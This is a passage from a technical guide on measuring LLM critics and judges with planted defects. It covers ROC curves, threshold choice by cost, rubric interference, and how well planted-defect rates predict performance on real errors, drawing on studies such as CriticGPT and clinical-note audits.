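Suppose a test shows that a critic misses half of the incomplete summaries. If the tester told it to be stricter, it would probably catch more of them, but it would also reject more complete ones. That moves the critic's *operating point*, its pair of detection rate and false-positive rate. Other changes improve its *separability*, so that it catches more incomplete summaries without rejecting more complete ones. The detection rate rises in both cases, so someone who watches only that rate can't tell which has happened.

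### Choosing a threshold for each criterion

If a critic gives scores, the tester can move its operating point without touching the prompt. Here is an invented critic that scores drafts from 0 to 10 on one criterion:

| Flag drafts that score | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 40% | 1% | 39 points |
| 5 or less | 60% | 3% | 57 points |
| 6 or less | 75% | 8% | 67 points |
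| 7 or less | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| 8 or less | 93% | 45% | 48 points |

The critic's *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots its detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Loosening the threshold moves the critic up and to the right along the curve. A critic that flags drafts at random stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Better separability bends the curve closer to the top left corner. The area under our critic's curve is about 0.9, which is also the chance that a random defective draft scores lower than a random clean one, counting ties as half.

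*Youden's J* is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, or the height of the curve above the diagonal. It is highest here at a threshold of 6. But J treats a point of detection as worth exactly one point of false positives, and that is seldom right. Most real drafts may be clean, and a miss may do much more harm than a false alarm. If $\pi$ is the prevalence of the defect, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{FA}}$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the average cost per draft is

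$$\pi\, C_{\text{miss}}\,(1-D) + (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{FA}}\, F$$

Suppose a false alarm wastes five minutes of an editor's time. Missing an unsupported claim costs two hours, because someone has to publish a correction, and missing a stray opinion costs ten minutes. If the critic has the same ROC curve on both criteria, these are the hours lost per 1,000 drafts:

| Threshold | Unsupported claims in 10% of drafts | Unsupported claims in 1% of drafts | Opinions in 10% of drafts |
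|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 121 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 | 82 | **10** | **9** |
| 6 | 56 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 | **45** | 20 | 18 |
| 8 | 48 | 39 | 35 |

The best threshold is 7 when unsupported claims are common and 5 when they are rare. It is also 5 for opinions, which do less harm. The threshold with the highest J isn't the best one in any of the three cases.

We can get the same answer from the slope of the curve. Loosening the threshold pays if each extra point of false positives buys more than this many points of detection:

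$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{FA}}}{\pi\, C_{\text{miss}}}$$

For common unsupported claims, this comes to $0.9 \times 5 / (0.1 \times 120)$, or 0.375. Going from 6 to 7 adds 10 points of detection for 12 points of false positives, a slope of 0.83, so it is worth doing. Going from 7 to 8 has a slope of 0.32, which is too low to be worth it.

A critic that writes comments may have no score to threshold, but the number of comments does a similar job. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include a particular bug, and also more likely to include nitpicks and invented bugs. They built a search method to control this trade. It repeatedly forced CriticGPT to quote another passage of code and comment on it, which produced 28 candidate critiques per answer. It then picked the critique with the highest value of

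$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The reward came from a model trained to predict people's ratings of critiques, and $\lambda$ set the bonus for length. Four values of $\lambda$ gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more spurious ones. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but never as precise as CriticGPT's. So changing $\lambda$ let each model trade precision for coverage, while CriticGPT's training had given it a better tradeoff between the two. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value was best for producing training data. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole data collection and training process at each value.

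### Changes that only made critics readier to flag

Fox and colleagues ran two versions of a prompt on the 300 clinical texts from MEDEC, identical except that one included an instruction to check for completeness. With that instruction, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false positives rose from 52.8% to 72.9%, so J fell from 35 points to 24. The areas under the ROC curve were nearly the same (0.80 and 0.81), and with thresholds set to give 10% false positives, both versions caught the same share of errors. None of the errors in MEDEC are omissions, so the instruction didn't help the judge find them and only made it flag more texts.

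The same clause also did little to help judges reading notes with omissions. It raised detection in all four comparisons, but it also raised false alarms. Asking for a score instead of a pass/fail verdict lowered both detection and false alarms.

Asking the judge eight times and combining the answers seemed to help more. With the prompt that asked for a score and mentioned completeness, the note with the omission scored strictly lower in 43% of pairs, up from 27%. Most of that gain came from breaking ties. An average of eight scores can take more values than a single score, so ties fell from 63% of pairs to 41%. Counting each tie as half a success, the improvement was only 5 points.

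One change of wording did a little better. The judge in Fox and colleagues' commercial product had an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false-positive rate was 12.1% for all three versions, so the replacement seems to have improved separability slightly, although the judge still ranked only 56% of the pairs correctly.

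A critic's operating point can also shift because of what accompanies the draft. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. They made 19 tasks, each with a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement. The review that exposed the problem was always in view. They then varied the *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the recommending assistant claimed to have taken. These are the pooled results when the reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they were about:

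| Trace | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed check of each requirement | 100% | 60% |
| Detailed check plus a claim to have re-examined one requirement | 100% | 60% |

Here, a confident account of careful checking made some critics more suspicious of good work, though people often worry that it will lead critics to approve bad work. One Qwen model's false-positive rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points. But in Ghafouri's health-record test, judges caught fewer misreported values when they also saw the agent's reasoning, so a tester can't assume that the effect always goes in the same direction.

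Chen and colleagues argue that the critics' ability stayed the same because $d'$ remained between 2.3 and 2.7. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the critics missed none of about 285 flawed recommendations with the two most detailed traces, so those values of $d'$ depend on the log-linear correction. A safer conclusion is that longer traces added false alarms when critics were already catching nearly every flawed recommendation. Chen and colleagues also attribute the effect to the traces' claims of verification rather than their length, partly because the last trace was the longest but raised no more false alarms than the one before. However, the last trace was only one step longer, with eight steps instead of seven, so length could still matter.

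They also calculate that if half of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, going from no trace to a detailed one raises the combined number of misses and false alarms from 202 to 300. That makes the detailed trace worse if the two errors are equally bad, and it breaks even only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If one recommendation in ten were flawed, a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad, because there would be fewer misses to prevent and more good recommendations to reject.

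A threshold on the Qwen model's stated confidence wouldn't have fixed its high false-positive rate. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. The models' comments were more useful. Across the five models, about 60% of the false alarms on unlabelled reviews included a complaint that the critic couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. When Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, that complaint disappeared. With the most elaborate trace, the Qwen model's false-positive rate fell from 96% to 65%, and no model's detection rate fell below 94% in any condition. Reading a sample of false alarms before changing anything takes little time, and it may show that the critic's input needs fixing more than its threshold does.

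### Giving the critic something to check

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by changing the question. Instead of asking whether anything was missing from a note, they had a model list the facts in the consultation and look for each one. One version did this in separate steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest, leaving about 38.
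3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent, and a further check looks again for any that seem absent.
4. A rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other version was a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check them within one answer. An automatic prompt optimiser had written it, and it worked only when the judge had plenty of room to reason. Fox and colleagues ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs gave it less than 10 out of 10. The table compares both versions with the best of their eight ordinary judges:

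| Method | Omissions detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt, flag if the score is below 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Separate steps, flag for less important facts too | 59.0% | 35.7% |

Both versions caught far more omissions than the ordinary judge, with no more false alarms, so separability improved. The version with separate steps detected 39.7% of omissions of critical facts, and the single prompt detected 58.9%. In the last row, J is again misleading. It rises from 22 points to 23 when the judge flags omissions of less important facts, but the judge then rejects more than a third of complete notes, because clinicians often leave such facts out.

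The single prompt caught more of the defective notes and cost about a tenth as much per note, but it returned only a score. The output of the separate steps included the missing fact and a quote from the transcript, so a clinician could check the flag in seconds. The single prompt's threshold was also hard to adjust. Most of the notes it caught had scored exactly 9, so tightening the threshold by one point cut detection to 14.3%.

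Fox and colleagues think a list helps because it gives the judge something specific to look for. To answer "Is anything missing?", the judge has to work out everything the note should contain, but it can answer "Does the note record an allergy to clindamycin?" just by searching the note. When they gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 57% to 63%. A simpler version of the separate steps, which left out the second step but required a verdict on each fact, reached 79%. The list therefore accounted for 6 of the 22 percentage points gained and the individual verdicts for the other 16, although the 63% comes from a single run.

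One overall score loses information because a single missing fact among 38 barely changes it. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On one set of notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-positive rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% at the same false-positive rate.

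Extra reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave the ordinary judge a large reasoning allowance without the list, it ranked 67% of pairs correctly. Adding the list raised this to 70%, still 9 points below the version that gave a verdict on each fact.

The quality of the list matters too. A cruder method listed about 62 facts per consultation, without checking which were important, and flagged any note that didn't cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of complete notes. When it flagged only notes whose share of facts covered fell below a threshold, it caught 20.9% of omissions with 10.0% false alarms. This critic needed a different threshold, whereas changing the threshold on the ordinary judges achieved almost nothing. A tester can find out which kind of critic they have by computing the ROC curve first.

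Neither main version worked well when the note still stated the missing fact elsewhere. The single prompt flagged four of those 57 notes, and the separate steps flagged none. The separate steps were also worse at finding added or altered content, ranking 66% of those pairs correctly compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge. A list of facts the note should contain doesn't help the judge find claims that don't belong there. A tester checking for both omissions and added or altered content may do best with a different method for each.

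### Judging criteria together or one at a time

A critic can apply a whole rubric in one call or judge each criterion in its own call. A single call uses less compute, but the other criteria in the prompt can change the verdict on a given criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference* and measures it by comparing a model's verdicts from the two methods. Qwen3 32B's two sets of verdicts on HealthBench conversations agreed on every criterion in only 36% of cases.

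That figure overstates the problem. The model gave the same verdict under both arrangements on 88.7% of individual criteria. With ten criteria per conversation, independent changes at that rate would leave about 30% of conversations fully consistent. Random variation can't explain the changes, though, because repeated runs under the same arrangement agreed at least 98% of the time. On a second dataset, where the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, the average difference between the two arrangements grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the verdicts.

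The proposed remedy is to train a model to give the same verdicts when it grades a full rubric as when it grades each criterion separately. After this training, Qwen3 8B's share of fully consistent cases on the second dataset rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, Qwen3 32B was fully consistent in only 36% of cases after the same training.

Consistent judgments can still be wrong, and the experiments don't measure detection or false-positive rates. Before training, two of the four models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged criteria separately, and the other two agreed with it more often when they judged them together. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong. The critic may judge some criteria better together, for example if looking for unsupported claims makes it notice a wrong total.

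A planted-defect test can show whether a critic judges a particular rubric's criteria better together in one prompt or separately. The tester runs the same drafts both ways and compares the detection and false-positive rates for each criterion, especially on copies with defects under other criteria. In the earlier invented test, the critic called drafts incomplete less often when they had another defect. If that gap disappeared when the critic judged completeness alone, interference between criteria would be a likely cause. The rates apply only to the arrangement tested, so a tester who adds a criterion to a shared prompt has reason to measure the old ones again.

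### Repairing the criterion instead

Sometimes the critic applies a criterion correctly, but the criterion is badly written. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for such criteria by comparing several attempts at the same task. In one example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet and wants the other sheets left alone. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, which will go out of date if the user edits the data. A rubric that checks only the values gives both attempts full marks, so it needs another criterion. A third attempt changes the style of a heading on another sheet. Whether it breaks the rule that "no other sheet is modified" depends on how the judge reads "modified", so that rule needs clearer wording.

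RubricCraft, their system, writes a rubric, has a judge apply it to attempts, and rewrites criteria that overlook errors or penalise valid solutions. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared its rubrics with simple ones that the same model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. The same judge applied both to spreadsheets from three models:

| | Simple rubric | RubricCraft |
|---|---|---|
| False passes: wrong spreadsheets that the judge passed | 42.6% | 29.5% |
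| False fails: correct spreadsheets that the judge failed | 2.6% | 0% |

A spreadsheet counts as wrong here if fewer than 80% of the cells that the task required the model to change matched a reference solution. A false pass is a miss, and a false fail is a false alarm. The rates of both fell, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.89, so the judge had become better at separating right from wrong, not just stricter. Requiring a perfect grade to pass would have cut RubricCraft's false passes to 9.0%, but the judge would then have passed only 63.4% of the spreadsheets that were at least 95% correct.

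Repairing the rubrics made little difference. In a test on one model's spreadsheets, the judge passed 47.3% of the wrong ones with the simple rubrics, 32.7% with RubricCraft's first drafts and 32.1% with the repaired rubrics. Almost all of the gain came from how RubricCraft wrote the first drafts. RubricCraft also had an advantage, because it had access to the differences between the reference solution and the original spreadsheet, and the simple rubric's writer did not.

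Those repairs used one attempt per task. With attempts from three models, false passes rose to 40.6%. Some of that increase may be an improvement, because the reference solutions contained mistakes. When AI reviewers audited 19 of these repairs, they judged 11 to be improvements and four to be harmful, and found errors in 11 of the 19 reference solutions. One harmful kind of repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, so agreement between attempts doesn't show that they are right. Disagreement between attempts can still reveal unclear criteria.

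After rewriting a criterion, the tester has to recheck the test set, because a copy that broke the old wording may satisfy the new one, and a clean draft may break a stricter version.

### Measuring the changed critic on new defects

A tester who tries many changes and keeps the best will tend to keep a lucky one. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true detection rate of 70%, and the tester runs each on 50 planted defects. If their results vary independently, the highest-scoring prompt will detect about 82% on average, but it will detect only about 70% of new defects. Choosing a threshold by looking at the results also inflates the score, usually by less.

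Fox and colleagues planned for this when they used an optimiser to rewrite their prompts. They divided the consultations into 45 for the optimiser to learn from, 20 for deciding which rewrites to keep, and 47 held back for a final test. For the prompt that checked individual facts, the selected rewrite improved the share of correctly ranked pairs by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations but was 2.3 points worse than the original on the final 47. The earlier gain came from eight wins and three losses (p = 0.23), so it was not good evidence of an improvement. In another attempt, the selected prompt flagged 2 of 22 clean notes (9%) during development but 22% of readings of clean notes in the main test.

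Fox and colleagues split the set by consultation because copies made from one source share most of their text. If the tester tunes a critic on one copy of a summary and tests it on another, the critic may do well because its prompt now suits that summary. This is more likely if the prompt includes worked examples. The clean parent would also be in both halves, so the tester would measure false positives on drafts already used to reduce them.

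The final test set needs defects with new wording as well as new source drafts, and preferably defects from a different writer. The 50 invented promises in Mohammadi's test were based on four sentences. A critic whose prompt listed those four sentences could catch all 50 promises, even in customer requests that weren't used for tuning, and still miss a promise worded differently. If a model wrote the defects for tuning, people or another model could write the ones for the final test.

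A critic can become fitted to the habits of whoever plants its defects, as CriticGPT did after learning mostly from bugs that contractors had inserted. McAleese and colleagues found that the version without the search method performed better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. It had learned not to report many types of error that the contractors rarely planted. Testing it on more bugs from the same contractors would not have revealed this, because those types would have been rare there too.

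A method can also resemble the planter's work without any training. Fox and colleagues planted omissions by listing facts from each transcript, and their best-performing methods look for omissions the same way. In the version with separate steps, the model that listed the facts had also built the answer key. They answer this objection partly with the cruder method that listed 62 facts, which used different prompts and a different model to extract them. On the 47 final consultations, it ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, about the same as their simpler version's 79%. A shared model is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but all the methods still depend on the idea that a good note is one that contains the facts on a list.

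The tester should use the final set only once. If a disappointing result leads to another change, those drafts have become part of the tuning, and the next measurement needs new ones. Running the original critic on the final set also helps. Suppose the revised critic beats the original by 20 points on the tuning defects but by only 3 on defects from a new planter. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from learning what the first planter tends to do. Harder defects alone can't explain the drop, because both critics were tested on the same ones.

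## Whether rates on planted defects hold for real ones

Suppose a critic catches 88% of the unsupported claims that a tester planted. We would like to conclude that it will catch about 88% of the unsupported claims in real drafts. That follows if the planted defects resemble natural ones in three ways:

- They are the same kinds of defect, in roughly the same proportions.
- Within each kind, they are about as hard to notice.
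- They are in drafts like the ones the critic will read in use.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Detection rates measured on altered figures may be a poor guide to how well the critic catches the errors of a writer who mostly exaggerates causes. A change from 8% to 80% is easier to detect than a change from 8% to 9%. An error in an otherwise perfect summary may be easier or harder to detect than the same error in a summary with four other problems.

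### Mutants and real faults in software

Software researchers had the same worry about mutants, the small artificial changes used in mutation testing. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For each fault, they checked whether test suites that exposed it also detected more mutants than suites that didn't.

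The answer was yes for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, often because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm or because the fix was to remove code. So mutants are a reasonable guide to which of two suites is better, but they don't represent a substantial share of real faults. A suite that detects 80% of mutants won't necessarily detect 80% of real faults.

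Later work weakened even the case for using mutants to compare test suites. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that larger suites detect more mutants and more real faults. Among suites of the same size, mutation scores were only weakly correlated with real fault detection. Still, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than random suites of equal size.

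The number of objections a critic raises corresponds to the size of a test suite. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invent more bugs also catch more inserted and natural bugs. Critics may therefore rank the same way on planted and natural defects just because some flag more of everything. Comparing critics at equal false-positive rates removes most of that effect.

### Planted and real mistakes in database answers

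*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) provides the clearest comparison for a critic. Venkat and Anjali audited a confidence score that their own company had designed, used in a commercial system that answers questions about databases. In this system, GPT-5.1 turns the user's question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, runs it and explains the result. The score then determines whether the system shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. The score combines automatic checks, the findings of a critic (GPT-5 mini), and the agreement among five separate attempts at the question.

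They planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. Automatic checks handled four of the kinds, such as a query that names a nonexistent table, and the system withheld all 240 of those answers. The critic was responsible for the other four:

| Planted error | Withheld with the error | Withheld without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year or date | 90% | 42% | 48 points |
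| Wrong calculation, such as an average instead of a sum | 75% | 38% | 37 points |
| Reversed comparison or sort order | 75% | 33% | 42 points |
| Part of the answer missing | 70% | 33% | 37 points |

They then looked at 1,515 answers GPT-5.1 had given on its own, 410 of which were wrong. The system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers and 35.7% of the right ones, a difference of 8 percentage points. In two further runs, one on a different set of questions, the difference was about 6 points. Someone who had tested only planted errors would have expected the score to separate right answers from wrong ones several times better than it did.

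The comparison is inexact because the right and wrong real answers come from different questions. The labels are also uncertain, because a model assigned them, people checked only ten, and a second version of the model raised the share of answers labelled correct from 73% to 83%. But the difference stayed small under both versions, so labelling errors of that size are unlikely to explain the small difference.

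Some of the shortfall probably arises because the real errors differ in kind from the planted ones. About 27% of real answers were wrong, but the checks for a misread intention, a bad link between tables and a wrong formula each flagged at most 5.5% of answers. Either GPT-5.1 seldom made those mistakes or the checks missed its versions of them. The checks were also less reliable on real answers than the results on planted errors suggest. When the check for a bad link between tables flagged an answer, the answer was still right 47% of the time.

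Real mistakes may also be harder to catch with this score because the model can repeat them. If GPT-5.1 misreads a question the same way in all five attempts, their agreement raises the score. A planted error changes only one of the five answers.

Finally, the answers contained other faults. The system instructed GPT-5.1 to add comparisons and interpretation, and the model sometimes claimed more than the data supported. In one answer, it wrote that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset" on the basis of a single count. The system capped the scores of 30% of answers because of unsupported claims, most of them in this commentary. Those answers were right 72% of the time, about the same as the rest, so the critic's objections, though often fair, were almost unrelated to whether the main answer was correct.

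### Getting the kinds of defect right

Language models can write errors that are convincing individually but still produce the different kinds of error in unrealistic proportions. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 196 faulty programs by Claude Sonnet 4 with 205 by students on an introductory course. Two of the researchers judged the programs without knowing who had written them. They took 83.7% of the model's programs for students' work and rated its errors more plausible than the students' (4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.78).

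The 83.7% means less than it seems to, because Keramati and colleagues don't report how many of the students' programs the judges took for students' work. If the figure was also about 84%, the judges couldn't tell the two apart. If it was 99%, they often could. The types of error are more informative:

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
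| Boundary, such as stopping one step too early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood problem or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Endless loop, variable scope or data type | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

More than two thirds of the model's errors were faulty conditions or boundary errors, compared with 37% of the students'. Many of the students' programs had several faults or a wrong overall approach. Some of this difference comes from the instructions, which told the model to make exactly one error per program. The judges' scale also gave higher scores to errors that they could recognise as a single misconception, which helps explain why the model's errors scored higher than real ones. A tester who keeps the planted defects that look most realistic could also end up with mostly single, easily recognised faults.

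For every model, generated programs also resembled real submissions less on problems that students had struggled with. Keramati and colleagues measured resemblance by finding a close match for each generated program among the real submissions and counting the structural edits needed to turn one into the other. Claude's best average was about 16 edits, while GPT-5 averaged between 81 and 101, depending on the prompt. The edit count measures whether a generated error has a real counterpart, but not whether that counterpart is common.

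If the test includes the right kinds of defect in the wrong proportions, the tester can reweight the results. Let $w_k$ be the share of natural defects that are of kind $k$, and $D_k$ the detection rate on planted defects of that kind. The expected rate on natural defects is

$$D_{\text{natural}} = \sum_k w_k D_k$$

A critic that catches 90% of faulty conditions and boundary errors and 50% of all other errors would have an overall detection rate of 77% on Claude's mix of errors and 65% on the students' mix. Correcting for the mix assumes that planted and natural errors of the same kind are equally hard to catch, and it requires a sample of natural defects to supply the weights.

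Reweighting can't account for defects that nobody thought to plant. Zhang and colleagues compared the automated check on their order-taking chatbot with a close human review of its conversations. Nobody had planted the chatbot's failures, although the customers were simulated by a program that was biased towards complicated orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged none.

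The rubric's three criteria were whether the chatbot understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. Reviewers found 30 recurring problems across all batches, and 15 of them had no criterion. These 15 included phantom items in the cart, orders the customer couldn't confirm, and mishandled allergies. A tester who planted defects for each criterion would have left out all 15.

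The critic had often flagged such problems anyway. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. It had no suitable criterion for these, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Adding one wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the final check didn't use the critic's verdicts and failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

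The result of 0 out of 23 fairly measures the whole system, but it is a poor guide to the critic's ability. A tester who gave planted defects to the critic alone could have got good results while the system let everything through. Running the same defects through the complete system would have exposed the missing connection.

### Natural defects that someone has already found

Planted defects, such as the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT, can also be harder to catch than natural ones. People reviewing code were less likely to cover all the serious problems when it contained one of those inserted bugs than when it contained one of ChatGPT's own bugs that a rater had already noticed. One reason is that McAleese and colleagues had asked the contractors for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss.

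Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) similarly found in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* that faults seeded by hand were harder to detect than real ones, while mutants generated by a program were about as hard to detect as real faults. How hard a planted defect is to detect depends heavily on who or what plants it and on their instructions.

However, the natural bugs in such comparisons are not a fair sample. A natural defect enters a test set only after someone has found it, so the set contains too many easy ones. Suppose half of all natural defects are easy and half are hard:

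| | Easy defects | Hard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people find | 80% | 20% |
| Share that the critic catches | 90% | 30% |

The critic catches 90% of easy defects and 30% of hard ones, which comes to 60% of all defects. But 80% of the defects that people find are easy, so on a test set of found defects, the critic catches $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\%$, or 78%. Planted defects that gave the correct rate of 60% would look too hard compared with that test set.

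Human raters miss many natural defects. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they showed its critique to a reviewer, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater without a critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The two figures cover different groups of answers, since the 24% includes only those CriticGPT objected to. A test set of natural defects built from the first raters' complaints would have contained none of these defects.

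Programming can avoid this problem because a program's tests can identify bugs that no person has noticed. McAleese and colleagues used test suites to sort ChatGPT solutions to difficult contest problems into correct and incorrect ones, then asked contractors to choose the correct solution from each pair. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't help significantly. This result may be too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the problems were unusually hard and the critic lacked the later search method. Results on bugs that raters have already caught may be too optimistic.

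Selection can also distort the mix of defects. Fox and colleagues describe a separate audit of clinical notes that commercial AI scribes drafted from recorded consultations. A panel checked each suspected error and confirmed 32% of suspected wrong doses but only 6% of suspected omissions. Many of the rejected omissions may not have been errors, but omissions are also harder to prove. A set of confirmed errors could therefore contain few omissions even if scribes often leave things out.

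Having two people read the same drafts gives some idea of how much they miss. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read 80 conversations with the chatbot. One found a defect in 15 of them and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so together they flagged 16. If their chances of noticing a defect were independent and every defect was equally easy to find, the total number of defective conversations would be about

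$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{15 \times 9}{8} \approx 17$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each person found and $m$ is the overlap. This is usually an underestimate, because both readers tend to find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones. Even so, the second annotator working alone would have missed nearly half of the defects.

### The drafts around the defect

Fox and colleagues' best ordinary judge correctly ranked 94% of their constructed pairs with added or altered content, but only 83% of the pairs from MEDEC, the collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. The difference could arise because planted errors are easier to detect, because the MEDEC task is harder, or both. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had to recognise the mistakes from medical knowledge instead of comparing the note with a source.

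A second comparison kept the task the same. Fox and colleagues ran three methods on 261 notes from the audit of commercial scribes. The panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and no error of any kind in the other 174. Each method kept the threshold it had used on the constructed notes. The last two columns give $d'$, the measure of separability, calculated here from the published rates:

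| Method | Constructed notes: detection / false positives | Real notes: detection / false positives | Constructed $d'$ | Real $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Separate steps, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Single prompt, flag if the score is below 10 | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

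Detection at least doubled on real notes, the opposite of what happened with the database answers. But false-positive rates also rose, at least sevenfold for two of the methods. The constructed notes were complete apart from one planted omission, whereas real notes leave out details throughout. The method with separate steps marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note and 1.1 from each constructed one.

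This makes both rates on the real notes hard to interpret. When a critic flags a note with a confirmed omission, it may be objecting to something else. The method with separate steps flagged 45 of the 87 notes and, by a rough word match, named the confirmed omission in 34. Counting only those 34 lowers its detection rate from 52% to 39%. The ordinary judge returns only a score, so its rate can't be corrected this way. The judge's improvement may come from invented or altered content in the same notes, which it detects well.

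The false-positive rates are probably overestimates, because a note in which the panel confirmed no error can still contain errors. In the audit, the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was.

Thresholds transferred worst. The single prompt's rule worked on the constructed notes because over 90% of the clean ones scored exactly 10, but only 56% of the real notes without a confirmed error did. With a threshold reset for real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of the real notes with an omission, at a false-positive rate of 5.2%. It still did slightly better than the ordinary judge, with about half as many false alarms, but its lead was much smaller than on the constructed notes.

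### Checking the rates on a small natural sample

A tester can check how well rates on planted defects carry over to real ones by labelling some real drafts. The tester should choose these drafts at random, not from complaints or low-rated work, to limit selection bias. Two people then label every draft on every criterion, with the source at hand and without seeing each other's labels. They settle their disagreements before anyone looks at what the critic flagged.

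The critic will probably report some defects that both readers missed. If an adjudicator confirms them, they belong in the answer key. But adding them raises the critic's detection rate, because the critic found all of them and nobody has searched equally hard for defects that it and both readers missed, so it helps to report the rate both with and without them.

Rare defects make random sampling expensive. If 5% of drafts break a criterion, 200 drafts will contain only about ten examples. It is cheaper to label more of the drafts that the critic flagged, as long as the tester also labels some that it passed and weights them correctly. Suppose a critic flags 100 of 1,000 drafts on one criterion. The readers label all 100, without knowing that the critic flagged them, and find 40 defective. They also label a random 100 of the 900 drafts that it passed and find two defective, which suggests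 about 18 among all 900. The estimated detection rate is

$$\frac{40}{40 + 18} = 69\%$$

Without the weighting, the estimated detection rate would be 40 out of 42, or 95%. The weighted estimate still depends heavily on a few drafts. If the readers had found four defective drafts among the passed ones instead of two, it would have been 53%. Any money left for labelling should therefore go mostly on drafts the critic passed.

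The tester can then put the planted and natural results side by side. Here are the planted results from the earlier invented test of summaries, with invented results from a random natural sample:

| Criterion | Planted defects caught | Natural defects caught | 95% interval for natural defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 44 of 50 (88%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 43% to 82% |
| Arithmetic | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 55% to 95% |
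| Completeness | 24 of 50 (48%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 12% to 51% |

Completeness is the weakest criterion in both sets, so an editor has good reason to check for missing content personally. Support and arithmetic rank in the opposite order in the two sets, but with so few natural defects this could easily be chance. Detection of support defects fell from 88% for planted ones to 65% for natural ones, so the tester should read the seven natural ones that the critic missed and look for what they have in common. If most of them are exaggerated causal claims, for example, and the planted ones were nearly all wrong figures, the next test set needs more exaggerated causal claims.

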